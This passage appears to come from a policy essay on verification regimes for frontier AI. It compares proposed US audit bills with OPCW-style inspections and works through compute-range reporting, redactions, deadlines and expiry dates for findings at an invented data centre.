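The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The bill therefore gives the company no guaranteed chance to correct a mistake before officials read it. Suppose a report arrived on Monday 7 December 2026:

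| Step in the July text | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developer tells the evaluator how it will carry out the recommended fixes | 21 December |
| Evaluator gives an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate | Seven days after hearing from the developer, so 28 December at the latest |
| Developer sends the government a follow-up report | 6 January 2027 |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | 6 January 2027 |

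The first reply is about fixes. A developer that thinks the evaluator got its facts wrong would have to say so in that reply or in the follow-up report, and neither has a section for factual disputes.

The developer gets more control over the public copy. It may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security and personal information, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and it must describe and justify what it removes. If federal or participating state officials think a redaction is too broad, they can ask the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security to review it within 30 days. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can also see the full report on request, and the bill exempts it from freedom of information requests.

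This division is sensible because the company can protect a secret from its competitors without hiding it from the regulator. But "risk-prevention mechanisms" is a worryingly broad category. Almost anything about how a company monitors its models could fit, including evidence that the monitoring is poor.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to these ideas when they appeared in an earlier bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice's Patrick Hedger as saying that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk.

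All of these bills are domestic. The US government would receive the full report on an American company but would have no reason to pass it to anyone else.

### Proposals for international agreements

Researchers have given more thought to how inspectors would get evidence than to who could edit their report. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI while protecting secrets. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two rely on monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

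*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains draft treaty articles. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have an international body track chips and check how their owners use them. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft includes challenge inspections.

If a device reported only that a data centre had stayed within its limit, nobody would need to write down anything secret, and there would be little to edit. But devices fail and people tamper with them. If either happened, inspectors would have to visit the site and write a report, and the inspected state would object to parts of it.

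### A findings sheet for an invented data centre

Inspectors can usually state their conclusion about a chemical plant without revealing confidential business information, but the figure that proves an AI data centre's compliance may be what the company most wants to hide. If a treaty limits training compute, the inspectors have to establish how much a company used, and a competitor could learn from that figure how efficiently the company trains its models.

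The obvious reply is to borrow the OPCW's range codes and its "as declared" entries. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors visit a data centre with 100,000 chips, where the company began a training run 90 days earlier. Their sheet might look like this:

| Line | Declared | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 50,000 to 200,000 | As declared |
| Size of the largest training run so far | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations | As declared |
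| Training runs above 10²⁶ operations this year | 1 | 2 |
| Result of the required test for cyberattack skills | Below the treaty's threshold | Test still running |

The inspectors check the second line by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the company uses, and the length of the run in seconds. If each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the company uses 40 per cent of that, the run has reached about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The inspectors see this number at the site, but readers of the sheet see only that it is between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷.

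That is good protection, as long as the rest of the report doesn't undo it. If the inspectors also wrote down the exact number of chips, the chip model and the start date, a competitor could do the same multiplication. If they gave only the range for the number of chips, the competitor's answer could be anywhere from 3.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷. But a large data centre's power supply is hard to hide, so a rival government might already have a better estimate of the number of chips.

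The same vagueness prevents other governments from confirming compliance from the sheet. The upper end of that estimate is over the limit, so they would have to trust the inspectors. The inspectors could leave the detailed records at the site in a jointly sealed container, as they can at a chemical plant, so that another team could repeat the calculation if someone later questioned the result.

#### Where ranges fail

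Reporting a range conceals the least when a company is close to the limit. Suppose the inspectors had measured 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations, with a 10 per cent margin of error either way. The true figure could then be above the limit of 10²⁷, so they would have to record an uncertainty. Anyone who knew the margin of error could work out that the measurement was between about 9.1 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷, a much narrower range than the one on the sheet. Negotiators could avoid this by telling companies to stop at 9 × 10²⁶ by the inspectors' measurement, since a run of that size would be legal even with the full error.

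Correcting an AI company's declaration also reveals more than correcting the chemical company's count of its plants. A competitor who read the third line of this sheet would learn that the company had trained a second large model this year, perhaps one it had not announced. The inspectors can't leave the correction out, because they came to look for undeclared training runs. They could keep it from other governments for a few weeks while the company explained it.

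Reporting a range instead of the exact test score protects sensitive information only if the score is below the threshold. A result above the threshold reveals to every reader that the company has a model with a dangerous skill, and possibly that the model is worth stealing.

A few inspectors would still know exactly how much compute several competing companies had used, and both companies and intelligence services would have reason to approach them for that information. The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe could eventually reduce the risk of leaks.

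On the whole, ranges would work well for compute limits if most companies stayed comfortably below the limits, but they would be much less useful for rules about what models can do.

### Findings before the inspectors leave

The OPCW's 24-hour deadline suits facts that inspectors can count. At the invented data centre, inspectors could finish the first three lines of the sheet on time, and the government would know their findings on those lines before they left.

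The fourth line is still open because testing a model can take weeks. METR had access to Anthropic's information for about eleven weeks before its November assessment. The inspectors could sign the sheet with the test marked as pending, list the data they were taking away, and send the result later. The state might then first see the result in the final report, as with chemical samples sent abroad.

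An AI treaty should therefore require a second closing meeting, by video if necessary, before the inspectors put a late result into the final report. A week would probably be enough for the company to point out a mistake in the test. If the result suggested an immediate danger, the inspectors should be able to tell their director at once and hold the meeting afterwards.

The rule makes less sense for evaluators like those in the SAFE AI Act draft, who would never leave. Their findings would have to be due at another time, such as before each release or at the end of each quarter.

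### Facts and judgement

An AI inspectorate could follow the OPCW's facts-only rule when checking compute, the number of training runs, or whether a company ran a required test.

It couldn't follow the rule when asked whether a model was safe. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Two competent evaluators could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. The methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in a proposed federal framework depend on methodologies that do not yet exist.

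Negotiators could respond by writing only rules that inspectors can check by counting. That would keep reports factual, but the things that are easiest to count, such as compute, only roughly indicate how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, a company could build a more capable model without using more compute, and inspectors would accurately report that it had complied.

A better answer is to divide the report into measurements, which would follow the OPCW's rule, and the inspectors' opinion, with their reasons and a figure for their confidence. Governments could then accept the measurements and dispute only the opinion. The annex for inspectors' differing observations would matter more in AI inspections than at a chemical plant, because inspectors would often disagree.

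### The last word on relevance

Inspectors should make the final decision on compute and similar figures, as they do at the OPCW. Otherwise the inspected state could delete the second training run from the invented sheet. Reporting the figures as ranges would make this rule easier for governments to accept.

The OPCW's rule would be hardest to apply to findings about cryptography. A weakness in widely used encryption would be relevant to a treaty on dangerous capabilities, so the inspectors could insist on including it in their report. No government with a serious intelligence service would agree to that. If it had to accept the rule, it would stop the inspectors from testing for cryptographic capabilities.

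The treaty could separate the decision to include a fact from the choice of words. Inspectors would decide whether a finding was relevant. For findings on a short list of especially dangerous subjects, such as encryption and biological weapons, they would have to use a standard sentence agreed in advance, which the state could not remove. It might read "the model exceeded the threshold for cryptographic research", and inspectors could not add anything to it, such as the method, the target or the amount of compute.

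The standard sentence would leave out some useful detail. A government deciding which of its own systems to repair would need to know which kind of encryption was affected. The separate warning could include that later.

### Comments from the state and the company

The right to annex comments would be the easiest rule to carry over. It lets the government explain the second training run but not remove it from the sheet. If the report is secret, the comments can be too.

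The OPCW gives only the inspected state the right to comment on preliminary findings. The EU's procedure shows that a company can answer for itself, and an AI inspectorate should probably let both the state and the company comment. Company engineers understand a training run far better than officials do, and the company and the government may disagree. After the June export directive, for instance, Anthropic and the US government might have described the same model quite differently. The government would insist on reading the company's comment first, in case it contained security secrets. The government should be able to black out those passages, but not the company's argument.

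The deadline for comments should depend on how quickly the thing being inspected can change. The OPCW's 30 days are reasonable for a plant that will be the same a month later. Fourteen days, the period the FRONTIER Act allows for a first reply, might suit AI better.

### Classification by the inspected state

The OPCW lets the inspected state set a report's classification but not its readership, and an AI treaty should keep that separation.

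The rule gives the state authority over information that it provides, which clearly includes a chemical company's production records. It is less clear, however, whether the rule covers a test score, because inspectors produce the score by running their own test on an AI company's model. If the state controlled the score, it could keep it secret indefinitely. The treaty would have to specify who controls results that inspectors generate.

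The inspected state could be allowed to classify everything except a short result with a fixed marking that lets all members read it. For the invented data centre, the inspectors could report in one line that they found no training run above the limit and that one test was still running. Governments without AI companies of their own would probably insist on at least that much, because otherwise they would be paying for inspections whose results they never saw.

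### Referring open points

AI inspectors would be unlikely to match the OPCW's record of no uncertainties at organic chemical sites. They often couldn't confirm that a model lacked some skill, because a better test might reveal it. If the director had to question the government about every such uncertainty and then inform a council of member states, the council would soon stop paying attention.

An AI inspectorate would need to distinguish doubts about the facts from doubts caused by the limits of the science. If a company refused to show its training records, the inspectors should put the question to the government at once, and to the council if the government didn't answer. If the available tests couldn't settle a question, the inspectors should say so in the report and try again when better tests existed.

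The deadlines would also have to be stricter than under the OPCW's rules, which don't specify how long clarification can take. In the July FRONTIER text, an evaluator who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to stop using the model, effective on receipt.

An international council probably wouldn't get that power, since the United States and China would each have to let the other vote on its companies' models. The council could still ask the inspected state to act, and could tell the other members if the state refused. A treaty could also require every member to have a domestic law like this one, so that the inspectors' referral would go to someone who could shut a model down.

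### Models that change after the visit

The site described in an OPCW final report will usually be much the same a month later. The invented company's training run, however, had reached 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations on the day of the visit and would pass the limit 55 days later even if the company added no chips. If the final report took 30 days, more than half of that time would be gone before anyone outside the inspectorate read it.

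The company might also change a release after the test by training the model further, giving it new tools or publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The inspectors should record exactly which version they tested. They could use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, so governments should find it one of the easier parts of the report to accept.

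The FRONTIER Act's July text deals with later changes more directly. If a change to a model, a new capability or new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator must send a supplemental report within seven days. Emergency orders also normally cover modified versions of a model, so a developer could not escape an order by retraining the model slightly. But an evaluator can only report changes it knows about. A domestic evaluator with continuous access might notice a change within days, whereas international inspectors who had gone home would depend on the government to tell them.

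For compute limits, the inspectors could give each finding an expiry date, based on how soon the run could reach the limit if the company used its chips at full speed. At the invented data centre, a run at full speed from the start would reach the limit of 10²⁷ operations in about 58 days. By day 90 the company would already have had the capacity to break the limit, so the finding would have to rest on records of how hard the chips had worked. From day 90, the company could reach the limit in as little as 22 days, so the inspectors would need to return before then or leave a monitoring device behind.
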